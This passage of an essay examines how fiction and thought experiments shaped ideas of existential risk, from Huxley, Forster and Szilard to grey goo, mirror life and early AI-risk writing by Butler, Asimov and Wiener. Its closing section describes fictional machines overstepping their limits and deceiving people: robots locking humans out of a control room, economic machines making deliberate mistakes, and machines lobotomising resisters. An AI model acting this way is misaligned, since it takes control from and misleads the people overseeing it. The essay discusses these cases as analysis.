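All this makes the account plausible, but the experiments measured creativity, empathy and tolerance of uncertainty, not whether readers of fiction find more real dangers. De Smedt and De Cruz also interviewed philosophers who write speculative fiction. These philosophers agreed that it has a special value, as people who write it might be expected to. One of them, Eric Schwitzgebel, was more guarded and said that emotion helps with some moral questions but should be set aside for others.

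### Cognitive estrangement

The literary critic Darko Suvin gave the best-known account of how science fiction makes people think. *Estrangement and Cognition* (Suvin, 1972) defines science fiction as "the literature of cognitive estrangement". Estrangement means making a familiar thing look strange enough that people start asking questions about it. Suvin took the idea from the playwright Bertolt Brecht, whose example was Galileo watching a chandelier swing. The motion amazed Galileo as if he had never expected it, so he looked for the rule behind it.

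"Cognitive" means that readers can reason about the strange world and connect it with their own. For example, someone who has read a story in which all cereals depend on one engineered bacterium may look at a uniform wheat field, normally a sign of good farming, and wonder how many strains of wheat the country grows. A flying carpet in a fairy tale gives readers nothing to work out, because they are not meant to think that carpets could fly where there is gravity.

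Canavan (2016), in *The "Suvin Event"*, reports that scholarly introductions to science fiction often discuss Suvin before H. G. Wells or Mary Shelley. Suvin valued the genre more as a "mapping of possible alternatives" than as a way to predict technology, which he did not consider its task. Suvin (1977), in *Science Fiction and the Novum*, wrote that a story's new element, the novum, is new relative to its author's time and place. An idea that startled readers a century ago may therefore seem ordinary now. In 2014 he conceded that people can judge what counts as cognition only from within some system of values, in his case the standpoint of exploited classes.

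### *Brave New World* and lost potential

Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) describes a world government that grows people in bottles, conditions them for their place in society and keeps them content with a drug. Its motto is "Community, Identity, Stability". Mustapha Mond, one of its rulers, has read Shakespeare but keeps such books from everyone else. In LitCharts' summary of the novel, Mond explains that the state bans old and beautiful things because they are not useful, and he does not deny that people have lost something.

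People usually think of a catastrophe as mass death or ruin. In *Brave New World*, Huxley extends the idea to a comfortable society in which everyone survives but humanity has given up most of what it could have become. Bostrom cites the novel as an example of this kind of disaster, which he calls a crunch. In his own version, a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement comes to dominate the world and uses advanced surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt. The citation shows only that the novel was a convenient way to explain the idea, not that Bostrom got it from Huxley.

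Bostrom's definition requires the loss to be permanent. The Russian philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev, quoted in Huxley's epigraph, raises the same worry when he asks how to avoid the "définitive" (final) realisation of utopias. Huxley can make his fictional state look secure, but that doesn't establish how long a real one would last.

Huxley and Bostrom also regret different losses. Mond's subjects have given up art, truth and deep attachments, whereas Bostrom is concerned that humanity would never reach a posthuman future. Although he had a vivid example, Bostrom judged crunches much less probable than sudden extinction and advised readers not to let crunches dominate their thinking.

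### "The Machine Stops" and dependence

In *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) imagined people living underground in separate rooms, where a vast Machine meets all their needs. A woman called Vashti is content there and dismisses her son Kuno's warning that the Machine is failing. Interesting Literature's *A Summary and Analysis of E. M. Forster’s ‘The Machine Stops’* (2021) recounts that when she complains to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus about faults in her music, the committee tells her only that it will forward her complaint "in its turn". People get used to the faults, including smelly bathwater and defective poetry. Then the Machine stops altogether, and only those living on the surface are left to rebuild.

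In Forster's "The Machine Stops", people slowly lose the ability to live without the Machine, until an ordinary breakdown is enough to kill them. Forster thus broadens the idea of catastrophe beyond a sudden blow to a healthy society, such as an attack or an asteroid impact. Researchers who write about gradual disempowerment describe a similar decline, in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI systems.

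Such a decline might go unnoticed if each year's change is small. Suppose a service gets 2 per cent worse every year, and people complain only if it has become more than 5 per cent worse since the year before. Nobody complains, but after 35 years the service is only about half as good as it was. An engineer could look for this in a real system by comparing the number of complaints with the number of measured faults, and could also test whether staff still know how to run the system by hand.

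Forster's collapse would be existential only if the people on the surface could never fully rebuild.

### An experiment with a film about a robot

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues tested whether a science fiction film gives viewers a clearer concept of a new technology. They randomly assigned 56 young adults (average age 21) to watch one of two films. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends his robot carer. The control film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, is about journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine, and it doesn't involve robots. The two groups found their films about equally absorbing, with average scores of 5.18 and 5.21 out of 7.

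Viewers then rated how clear an idea they had of humanlike robots that help elderly people, first straight after the film and again online about 16 days later. On a five-point scale, those who had seen the robot film scored 1.00 point higher the first time and 0.97 points higher the second. These differences are large, slightly more than one standard deviation of the ratings, and the first has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.5 points.

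The film had no clear overall effect on people's willingness to use such a robot. The differences were 0.16 and 0.12 points, and with so few viewers the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Appel and colleagues found an indirect path, in which viewers with a clearer concept felt that robots fitted their principles better, and those viewers were more willing to use one. But the experimenters randomised only the films, so the later links in the path are correlations, and people who already liked robots may have given higher ratings throughout.

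A story can make a concept clearer without making it more accurate. Viewers rated statements such as "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people", but nobody asked them to name any. The robot in the film talks easily and helps with burglaries, so a viewer who took it as a guide to the care robots of the time would have had a clear but mistaken idea of them. De Smedt and De Cruz describe an experiment in which people read invented facts in a story and later claimed to have known them before reading it. A story about a danger could likewise give people a clear but false picture of it.

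The choice of control film also limits what we can conclude about stories from the experiment. Because only one film featured a robot, viewers may have learned from the information about robots rather than the plot. Appel and colleagues suggest a comparison with a documentary containing similar information, which would be a much better test of what the story adds.

### Arguing by analogy from a story

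Some philosophers use a story as evidence in an argument. Stoner (2020), in *Stable Strategies for Personal Development*, does this with a short story by Eileen Gunn about Margaret, an office worker who wants to be the boss. She buys a genetic enhancement based on insects, which gives her a tongue like a stiletto and, later, compound eyes. It also changes her mind, so that she becomes less patient and less interested in other kinds of life, and in the end she bites off her manager's head. Stoner's argument runs roughly as follows:

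1. The enhancement is probably bad for Margaret, although it does exactly what she paid for.
2. It is bad for her because her present values do not suit her, and success in pursuing them makes her less likely to outgrow them.
3. Nearly everyone resembles her in both respects.
4. Radical enhancement would therefore probably be bad for nearly everyone.

The analogy holds only if real people have the features that explain why Margaret's choice was a mistake, and don't differ from her in some other way that would make the same choice good for them. Real enhancements don't have to involve insects.

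Readers can check the first step by reading Gunn's story, which Stoner asks them to do before they continue. He supports the third step partly with a 2013 psychology study, which found that people of all ages thought they had changed a lot but would change little in future. That finding is a reasonable answer to anyone who says their values are now settled. However, values that will change later may still suit a person now, so the study does not show that most people resemble Margaret in that respect. Stoner relies mainly on his own experience to show that success would trap people. At 16 he would have remade his body and mind to excel at football, and he is relieved that he could not. Psychologists could test the claim better by following people who achieve an early ambition and seeing whether their values change more slowly afterwards.

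Whoever applies a story to the real world has to do this checking, because novelists have no duty to. Fiala (2023) points out in *Science Fiction and the Boundaries of Philosophy* that fiction presents any argument from a particular perspective and also aims to entertain, while philosophers are expected to answer objections. Someone who compares a real payment network to Forster's Machine, for instance, should find out whether everyone depends on the network, how many people can repair it and whether shops could still take cash.

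Stoner also thinks such arguments can help people examine their values but cannot justify policies for technologies that do not exist. He compares them to the case of a terrorist who has hidden a bomb and will reveal its location only under torture. The case may show that torture is not wrong in every conceivable situation, but it does not justify letting real officials torture suspects, because real situations are nothing like it.

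### When the author decides the outcome

The main objection to learning from stories is that authors decide what happens and can therefore rig the case. De Smedt and De Cruz discuss an episode of the television series *Battlestar Galactica* in which enemy ships keep finding the fleet that carries the last human survivors. The fleet's leaders suspect that the enemy is tracking a passenger liner with 1,345 people aboard. They destroy the liner, the pursuit ends and 47,973 people survive. De Smedt and De Cruz say the decision turned out to be right on utilitarian grounds. But the writers could just as easily have let the pursuit continue, and the same decision, made on the same information, would have looked like a pointless massacre. In the original script the pilots saw people inside the liner, but the network objected, and the finished episode shows only an ambiguous movement behind the portholes.

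Authors can also choose background conditions that favour their conclusion. In Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), people on the Moon live happily without laws. Critics of such a society would ask who protects people's rights and how to correct for wealth that past generations gained unjustly. In the novel, a murdered man's friends kill the murderer, and a character says this causes no problem. The question of unjust wealth hardly arises, because the inhabitants or their recent ancestors arrived as convicts and started out equal. Heinlein describes conditions in which anarchy might work, but does not show that real people could create them.

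Suvin argues that in fairy tales the world itself favours or opposes the hero, but in science fiction nothing in the laws of nature guarantees that the characters will succeed or fail. This rules out one kind of rigging, though the author still chooses the plot. Philosophers invent their cases too, but a thought experiment is usually short enough for readers to see most of its assumptions. A novel may have hundreds, and its absorbing detail makes them harder to spot.

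People can also be selective about which stories they use. Stoner cites two philosophers, Alberto Giubilini and Sagar Sanyal, who observed that the few appeals to fiction in the human enhancement debate come mostly from opponents of enhancement. Even if each story were fair, a collection chosen this way would be one-sided.

The best reply to the objection that authors control how their stories end is that stories should only suggest hypotheses, which people then judge by other evidence. The author's control of the ending then matters much less. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, bases this separation on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between how someone arrives at a hypothesis and how they support it. Bakshi uses fiction as one source of ideas about what general intelligence needs, but keeps an idea only if at least two independent fields of research support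 it.

The reply works only if the later test can reject bad ideas, and Bakshi gives little sign of how strict the test is. He reduced his list from thirty candidates to twenty-three because some overlapped, and he does not report dropping any because of contrary evidence. Testing also cannot find dangers that nobody suggests. Bostrom notes that films seldom show humanity suddenly dying out without warning, because there would be little to watch, so people who get their hypotheses from fiction may never consider dangers that would make a dull story.

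This kind of evidence also cannot settle some of what a story suggests. Political scientists can study whether surveillance makes governments last longer, which is relevant to whether Huxley's World State could survive. But anyone who believes its contented citizens have lost something worth having will need a moral argument.

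## Dangers imagined in the past and what became of them

Poets and novelists described the end of humanity long before most scientists thought it could happen. In *Darkness* (1816), Lord Byron imagined a lifeless Earth, probably inspired by the gloom that followed the eruption of Mount Tambora. His friend Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826) is about the sole survivor of a worldwide plague in the late twenty-first century. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024) traces such stories back to an 1805 French novel by Jean-Baptiste Cousin de Grainville, in which humanity dwindles through infertility. In H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* (1895), a traveller goes 30 million years ahead and finds the world cold, dark and nearly empty.

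Scientists had reasons to be slower. Until the French zoologist Georges Cuvier showed that bones from Siberia and North America belonged to vanished kinds of elephant, most naturalists doubted that any species could die out. In Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, the historian Thomas Moynihan describes another obstacle, which is that many educated people believed the universe was full of intelligent life and that nothing of value could be lost from it for good. The philosopher Immanuel Kant was ready to bet everything he owned that at least one of the other visible planets was inhabited. Religious stories about the end of the world did not challenge this belief, because they usually promised a judgement and an afterlife. As late as 1945, scientists did not agree on anything that could kill everyone, apart from the eventual running down of the universe.

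Fiction was therefore first to raise the general idea of extinction, but it is less clear that it was first to raise particular dangers. Three questions apply to each of seven well-known later cases. Did someone imagine the danger before specialists worried about it? Do documents or first-hand accounts show that the imagined version changed a decision? Did later evidence confirm the danger?

### Wells's atomic bombs and Szilard's chain reaction

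The physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's *The World Set Free* (1914) in Berlin in 1932. The novel describes atomic power and a war in which atomic bombs destroy the world's major cities. In *England 1933*, his recollections of the period, Szilard says he took the book for fiction and did not ask himself whether such things could happen. His account casts doubt on the popular story that he got the idea for the atomic bomb from Wells.

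In September 1933 Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist, had dismissed talk of large-scale atomic energy as "moonshine". Szilard thought about this as he walked around London, and while crossing a road he saw how it might be done. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each nucleus that split could split two more, those two could split four, and so on. After eighty doublings, a single round would split about 1.2 × 10²⁴ nuclei. That many nuclei of uranium, which later turned out to be suitable, weigh nearly half a kilogram.

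Wells had more influence on what Szilard did with the idea. In 1934 Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction and assigned it to the British Admiralty, because that was the only way to keep it secret. He explained that he understood what a chain reaction would mean "because I had read H. G. Wells". In *America 1938 through November 1940*, he recalls saying to himself, "H.G. Wells, here we come!" when he heard in January 1939 that uranium nuclei could split.

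Szilard then urged other physicists not to publish their results on uranium. Enrico Fermi thought a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, which he put at 10 per cent when his colleague Isidor Rabi asked what he meant. Rabi answered that 10 per cent is not remote if it means that people may die of it. Fermi and Szilard both thought they were being conservative, Fermi by playing down the possibility and Szilard by assuming it would happen and taking precautions. Wells's novel could help Szilard picture what was at stake, but neither man could use it to check whether 10 per cent was right.

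The evidence that Wells influenced a decision is good but imperfect. Szilard told the story more than twenty years afterwards, and in one version he misdated the novel to 1933. But the patent is on record, and it stayed secret until 1949. It also shows how little he knew in 1934. He relied partly on beryllium, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, and on heavier kinds of neutron that nobody had observed. The physicists who ignored him in those years were being reasonable, and by December 1938 he had himself given up and asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent.

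A specialist had recognised this danger before Wells, too. In 1904 the chemist Frederick Soddy suggested that anyone who could release the energy in atoms would have a weapon capable of destroying the Earth, and Wells dedicated the novel to Soddy's book *The Interpretation of Radium*. The bombs of 1945 proved Wells right that atomic energy could be used as a weapon, but he was wrong about much of the detail. In the novel, airmen throw the bombs over the side of their aircraft by hand, and the bombs go on exploding for days.

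### Setting fire to the atmosphere

The fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the air came from the physicists designing one. In an interview published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015), Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, described how it began. In 1942 Edward Teller asked a group of about eight physicists at Berkeley whether the heat of an explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release more heat, which might make more nitrogen fuse, and so on around the world. Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to go and tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Bethe calculated that the reaction was incredibly unlikely.

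The best-known analysis, by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from August 1946, a year after the first test, so it cannot be the calculation that the test's leaders relied on. Its logic is simple. A fire in the air can spread only if the burning region produces energy faster than it loses energy as radiation. The three physicists compared the two rates at different temperatures:

safety factor = energy lost per second ÷ energy produced per second

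"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", a 1946 Los Alamos report, examined whether a nuclear explosion could start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air. It calculated a safety factor, the rate at which the heated air would lose energy divided by the rate at which fusion would produce it. If the factor is above 1, the reaction dies out. The report used the more dangerous value wherever a quantity was uncertain, and one version of the calculation assumed that nitrogen nuclei react every time they collide. The factor still stayed above 1, although it fell to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. To heat enough air to that temperature, a bomb would have to burn something like a million kilograms of fissile material with perfect efficiency, whereas the first bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

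Konopinski, Marvin and Teller admitted that a more complicated kind of burning remained a distant possibility, and they asked for further work. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded that neither the air nor the sea could burn in this way under any circumstances. They found that an ocean could burn only if it had about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as Earth's oceans do, and that igniting it would take a bomb of 20 million megatons.

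The danger that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere was easier to investigate than most, because physicists could write down an equation for it. Oppenheimer went to see Compton because of this worry, and Teller put Konopinski on the problem, but the test still went ahead.

The legend that the bomb's builders calculated a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and went ahead anyway takes its number from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) gives Compton's limit for acceptable risk as three in a million and says that the calculated risk was slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. Kent, a physicist, found nothing in the 1946 analysis from which anyone could derive such a probability. Bethe said in the 1970s,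 in response to Buck's article, that she had completely misunderstood Compton. In 2000, when Kent contacted him through an intermediary, Bethe suggested instead that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head". Kent thinks Compton probably did give Buck the number, because Compton never corrected her. If so, it was a guess by an administrator who, according to Bethe, had never seen the calculations.

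The physicists may also have grown more confident over the years. Soon after the war, Time reported that Bethe had told a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely". By 1991 he was calling the idea "absolute nonsense".

### *Red Alert* and the Moscow–Washington hotline

In *Red Alert* (1958), which Peter George published under the name Peter Bryant, an American general who believes that war with the Soviet Union is inevitable sends his bombers to attack without permission, so that his government will have to join in. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling complained that novelists had been more explicit than analysts about how an accidental war might start, and wrote that George's plot "exceeds in thoughtfulness any nonfiction available on how war might start". He supposed that George had invented the crucial details, much as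 a mystery writer makes a crime hard to solve, so he did not think the book showed that a real general could do this.

Schelling himself argued that an accident can start a nuclear war only if somebody decides to attack because of it, and that people are most likely to do so when striking first brings a great advantage. Suppose a radar operator reports missiles that may not exist. If an attack would destroy the country's bombers on the ground, its leaders have only minutes to use them. The other side knows this, so it has a reason to attack first, and each side's fear increases the other's even without a rogue general. If both sides have weapons that can survive an attack, such as missiles on submarines, both can wait and find out what happened. Schelling therefore wanted forces that could survive a surprise attack. He also wanted ways for the two governments to reassure each other after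 an accident and to stand down from high alert at the same time.

People often credit fiction with inspiring the Moscow-Washington hotline. Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* cannot have done so, because it came out in 1964, a year after the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up the link. Peter George's *Red Alert*, the novel on which Kubrick based the film, is a better candidate because it includes a direct line between the leaders. But Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, find that Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, were already proposing a hotline to American officials in 1958, the year the novel appeared and two years before Schelling discussed it in an article. Crypto Museum dates the idea to 1954. George may have influenced Schelling, but the chronology does not establish it.

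Gorkin put the idea to both Nikita Khrushchev and John F. Kennedy in 1960, and the United States formally proposed a link in April 1962. Talks then stalled until the Cuban Missile Crisis that October, which showed both sides how dangerous slow messages could be. They signed the agreement in June 1963, apparently prompted much more by the crisis than by a story.

The red telephone is also a legend. The hotline was a teletype, which prints written messages, because officials feared that leaders on the telephone might speak hastily or be mistranslated. It was first used in a crisis during the Six-Day War of 1967. President Lyndon Johnson and Premier Aleksey Kosygin didn't use it during the more than three weeks of rising tension before the war, but then exchanged 19 messages in six days. Johnson thought it had helped. Simon and Simon call it a poor channel for negotiation, partly because messages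 arrive faster than ordinary diplomats can supply the information needed to answer them.

Specialists were also worrying about accidental war. In 1958 Fred Iklé and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, completed a secret study of accidental and unauthorised nuclear explosions. Later events supported this broader fear more than George's plot, since no general has started a nuclear war on his own but warning systems have given false alarms. In 1979 a training program made American warning screens show a large Soviet attack, and in 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist.

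### *WarGames* and Reagan's question

The influence of *WarGames* (1983) is unusually well documented, though the film led to nothing that would count as protection against an existential risk. In it, a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. President Ronald Reagan watched it in June 1983. According to *Dark Territory* (2016), by the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan summarised the plot a few days later at a White House meeting about nuclear weapons and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, which set a national policy for protecting government computers and communications.

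In 1967, years before the film, Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, warned that outsiders could get into computers shared by many people. He went on to chair a Defense Department study of the problem. Kaplan reports that the screenwriters consulted Ware while writing the script. Ware's warning thus reached the president through the film, after years of having little effect through official channels.

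This is good evidence that the film prompted Reagan's question, but weaker evidence that the directive would not have existed without the film. Officials at the National Security Agency already wanted more control over computer security, and the directive is concerned largely with foreign intelligence services rather than curious teenagers. It also gave the agency more power over civilian systems than Congress would accept, so in 1987 Congress gave much of that work to a civilian agency. The fear of intruders proved well founded. By 1986 hackers in West Germany were breaking into American military computers and selling what they found to the KGB. The film's other danger, a computer that tries to launch missiles on its own, has not occurred.

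### Spaceguard

Arthur C. Clarke's *Rendezvous with Rama* (1973) begins with an asteroid that devastates northern Italy in 2077. Humanity responds by setting up Project Spaceguard to find the next one in time. In 1992 a NASA working group proposed a real network of telescopes, called it the Spaceguard Survey and acknowledged that the name came from Clarke. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across within ten years. It met the goal slightly late, by about 2011.

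Clarke clearly supplied the name, but it is doubtful that he supplied the motive. According to Beard and Torres, Byron had already wondered whether people might use steam power to hurl mountains at an approaching comet. In 1967 engineering students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed a mission to deflect the asteroid Icarus. The physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues published evidence in 1980 that an impact had wiped out the dinosaurs. In 1989 an asteroid a few hundred metres across passed the Earth, and astronomers noticed it only afterwards. Congress asked NASA to study the problem the following year, and became more interested in 1994, when pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and left marks as large as the Earth.

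Astronomers now know that the impacts Clarke imagined are a real danger, but they know of no large asteroid that is likely to hit the Earth in the next hundred years. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that an asteroid or comet will cause an existential catastrophe in that time at about one in a million, in a table that Hear This Idea reproduces. Investigating the danger lowered the estimate of the risk.

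### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined machines the size of large molecules that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, one machine would become about 69 billion after ten hours, or 36 doublings. In less than two days the copies would outweigh the Earth if they had enough raw materials, but Drexler said they would run out first. He feared that tough machines of this kind might escape, feed on living things and reduce the biosphere to dust. This scenario became known as "grey goo".

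Drexler was promoting the technology, so here too the warning came from inside the field. Others spread it. The computer scientist Bill Joy cited it in a widely read essay in *Wired* in 2000, and Michael Crichton put swarms of tiny machines in his thriller *Prey* (2002). In 2003 newspapers reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo, though he later said he had never used the phrase.

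An American act of December 2003 that funded nanotechnology also ordered a study of whether its development needed standards, with self-replicating machines first on the list of subjects. In Britain, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering reported in 2004 that they had found no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible. They recommended paying more attention to the tiny particles that factories were already making, which people might breathe in.

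In 2000 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated the heat that Drexler's self-replicating machines would give off as they ate the biosphere, which Drexler's doubling had left out. Machines slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would take about 20 months to finish, giving people time to notice. Faster machines would produce more heat and be easier to detect.

Drexler revised his view in *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), written with Chris Phoenix. The paper argued that manufacturing on this scale would not require free-roaming machines. A desktop-sized factory could build a second one from chemicals that someone supplied, but it could not escape and feed itself. Anyone who wanted grey goo would have to design it deliberately, which would be difficult. The paper withdrew only the warning about an accident, though some people took it as a full retraction. Phoenix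 and Drexler still thought somebody might build such machines on purpose, but they worried more about new weapons. Nobody has built either the free-roaming machines or the desktop factory, so the evidence does not support the original warning. People also disagree about whether ethicists should have spent time on it.

### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some mirror-image proteins, which are useful in medical research because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would have all its handed molecules reversed.

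Nobody has made one. In December 2024, however, CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports, 38 scientists warned that mirror organisms could endanger other life. Their argument, in the journal *Science*, went roughly like this:

1. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules, so they may fail to detect or destroy mirror bacteria.
2. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check may be unable to infect or digest them.
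3. Mirror bacteria could live on nutrients that have no handedness, such as glycerol.
4. They could therefore spread through people, animals, plants and soil with little to stop them.

Researchers can check these steps one at a time. Without building the organism, they can expose immune cells to mirror proteins or grow ordinary bacteria on nutrients that have no handedness. The last step is the hardest to test, because a bacterium that survives in a flask may still grow too slowly to compete in soil.

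Storytellers had long explored the idea of mirror-image biology. In Clarke's "Technical Error" (1946), an accident reverses an engineer's whole body, and ordinary food can no longer nourish him. In 2010 *Wired* warned in a headline that mirror cells might kill everyone. But the warning that got a response came from specialists, some of whom had wanted to make mirror cells. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, gave up her own project.

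By 2026 scientists largely agreed that mirror life was dangerous but were still arguing about what to prohibit. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the biologist John Glass as saying that pretty much everyone agrees on that description. According to the article, mirror life is still strictly hypothetical, but preventing it is proving difficult because the research that might lead to it could also produce better medicines, so scientists have to decide where useful work on mirror molecules should stop. Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, reported in June that some were campaigning to ban or at least heavily restrict such research. In November Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported a possible way to detect mirror organisms. Detection would help people enforce a ban but would not by itself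 stop an organism that had already spread.

### Forgotten warnings

No storyteller in these seven cases clearly identified a danger before specialists did. Wells had read Soddy, the makers of *WarGames* had talked to Ware, and physicists, engineers and biologists raised three of the other dangers themselves. The stories did more to help people understand a danger, or to bring it to a president's attention, than to identify it. But these cases are famous, and a different set might not show the same pattern.

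Famous warnings that came true cannot show how often such warnings are right, because people seldom remember the ones that were wrong. Suppose five warnings in fiction turned out to be correct. If writers had issued 50 warnings in all, one in ten was right, but if they had issued 5,000, only one in a thousand was.

Some imagined dangers have not come about. A character in Jules Verne's *Five Weeks in a Balloon* (1863) suspects that the world will end when an enormous boiler blows it up. In 1870 the geologist Alexander Winchell described the planets falling one after another into the Sun and the suns piling up in a cold heap. More recently, people feared that a particle collider at the Brookhaven laboratory in New York might create a "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. The collider started up in 2000 and did not destroy the Earth. Kent showed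 that even the experts' reassurances were careless. One group at first said that an upper limit of roughly one in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the planet left "a comfortable margin of error", and it withdrew such remarks after he objected.

An equally important rate is the share of real dangers that anyone imagined in advance. In 1974 chemists worked out that the gases in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. No famous novel had prepared the public for this danger. A list of successful predictions leaves out such cases.

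To measure either rate, a researcher could list every danger in the novels published in a given period and set the rules for a correct warning before looking up what happened. Wells's warning would count as correct if the rules required only an atomic bomb that could destroy a city, but not if the bomb had to work as he described. Successful prevention would also make warnings harder to judge. If nobody ever builds a mirror bacterium, the warning of 2024 may look like a false alarm in fifty years, even if it was correct. And because humanity has never suffered an existential catastrophe, the researcher could check only whether the imagined mechanism was real, not whether it would have killed everyone.

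## How thought experiments shaped the idea of AI as an existential risk

In early stories about dangerous machines, the machines usually turn against their makers. Most researchers who worry about AI now describe a different danger, in which a machine pursues a goal that its makers specified badly. They call this misalignment, an AI system's pursuit of goals that its designers or users did not intend. The idea took about 140 years to develop. Samuel Butler described the danger in 1863, before there were any specialists, so writers thought of it first, unlike the dangers of the atomic bomb and mirror life.

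### Butler's kindly machines

Butler, an English writer, published *Darwin Among the Machines* under the name Cellarius in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life that was evolving much faster than plants or animals. The watch, for example, had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. People kept giving machines more power to regulate themselves, and Butler thought this power would do for machines what intellect had done for humans. He expected humans to become the inferior race eventually.

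Butler's machines gain control without rebelling, because more people every day spend their lives looking after them. The machines need people to build, feed and repair them, so Butler expected them to treat people kindly, as people treat horses and dogs. He urged his readers to destroy every machine at once, and added that if they found this impossible, their servitude had already begun.

Butler's letter is partly a joke (he looks forward to a fertile union between two steam engines), but in it he proposes a serious test of whether people depend on a technology, which is whether they could still give it up. He also distinguishes losing control of machines from losing a fight against them.

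Later writers preferred to imagine a fight between humans and machines. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the danger, lists Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921) directly after Butler's letter. In the play, which introduced the word "robot", artificial workers rise up and destroy humanity.

### Asimov's laws and how they fail

Isaac Asimov was tired of that plot by 1940. In a passage quoted by Roger Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, he says his own robots were "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers". With his editor, John W. Campbell, he gave them three laws, in order of priority:

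1. A robot must not injure a person, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. It must obey people's orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. It must protect itself, unless this conflicts with either of the other laws.

The laws first appeared in print in *Runaround* (Asimov, 1942), a story about two engineers on Mercury with a robot called Speedy. They need selenium to repair the equipment that protects them from the Sun, and one of them casually tells Speedy to fetch some. But a corrosive gas surrounds the selenium pool, and Speedy's manufacturer has strengthened his Third Law because he is expensive. Speedy walks towards the pool until his drive to protect himself balances the order, then circles it for hours.

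Suppose, using invented numbers, that the order pulls Speedy forward with a strength of 10, and the danger pushes him back with a strength of 20 divided by his distance from the pool in miles. The two balance at 2 miles, so he gets stuck there. The engineers add more gas to drive him away, but if this raises the 20 to 30, the balance only moves to 3 miles, and he drifts back as the gas disperses. One engineer then walks out into the deadly sunlight, and the First Law overrides the other two. All three laws work as designed, and Speedy is neither disobedient nor malicious.

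Clarke treats Asimov's stories as a thought experiment about a design and sorts its failures. Some come from vague words. A robot told to pull a bar "firmly" bends it, because robots are stronger than people. A mind-reading robot tells people what they want to hear because it counts hurt feelings as harm. Other failures involve control. One robot keeps humans out of a control room because it can hold an energy beam more steadily than they can, and the machines that run the world's economy make deliberate mistakes so that people still feel needed. In 1985 Asimov added a "Zeroth Law", which put humanity's interests above any individual's. Clarke thought this made the robots more likely to behave like guardians who know best.

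Asimov's robot stories refute the claim that a few sensible rules are bound to keep a machine safe. They cannot show how often real rules would fail, because his plots depended on the rules failing. He was relieved that he could always find a new plot in the 61 words of his Three Laws of Robotics.

Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) makes a similar point more darkly. In Muehlhauser's summary, machines must serve people and guard them from harm, so they interfere in every part of human life and lobotomise anyone who resists.

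### Wiener and the literal-minded wish

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), applied this worry to real programs in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He rejected the common belief that machines can produce only what people have put into them. Draughts programs could already adjust their strategy by studying past games, and they could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. The programmers might eventually work out why a program had made a move, but perhaps only long after the game.

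Wiener illustrated the danger with stories in which magic grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and soon learns that factory machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending him £200 in consolation. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy makes a broom carry water and nearly drowns because he cannot stop it.

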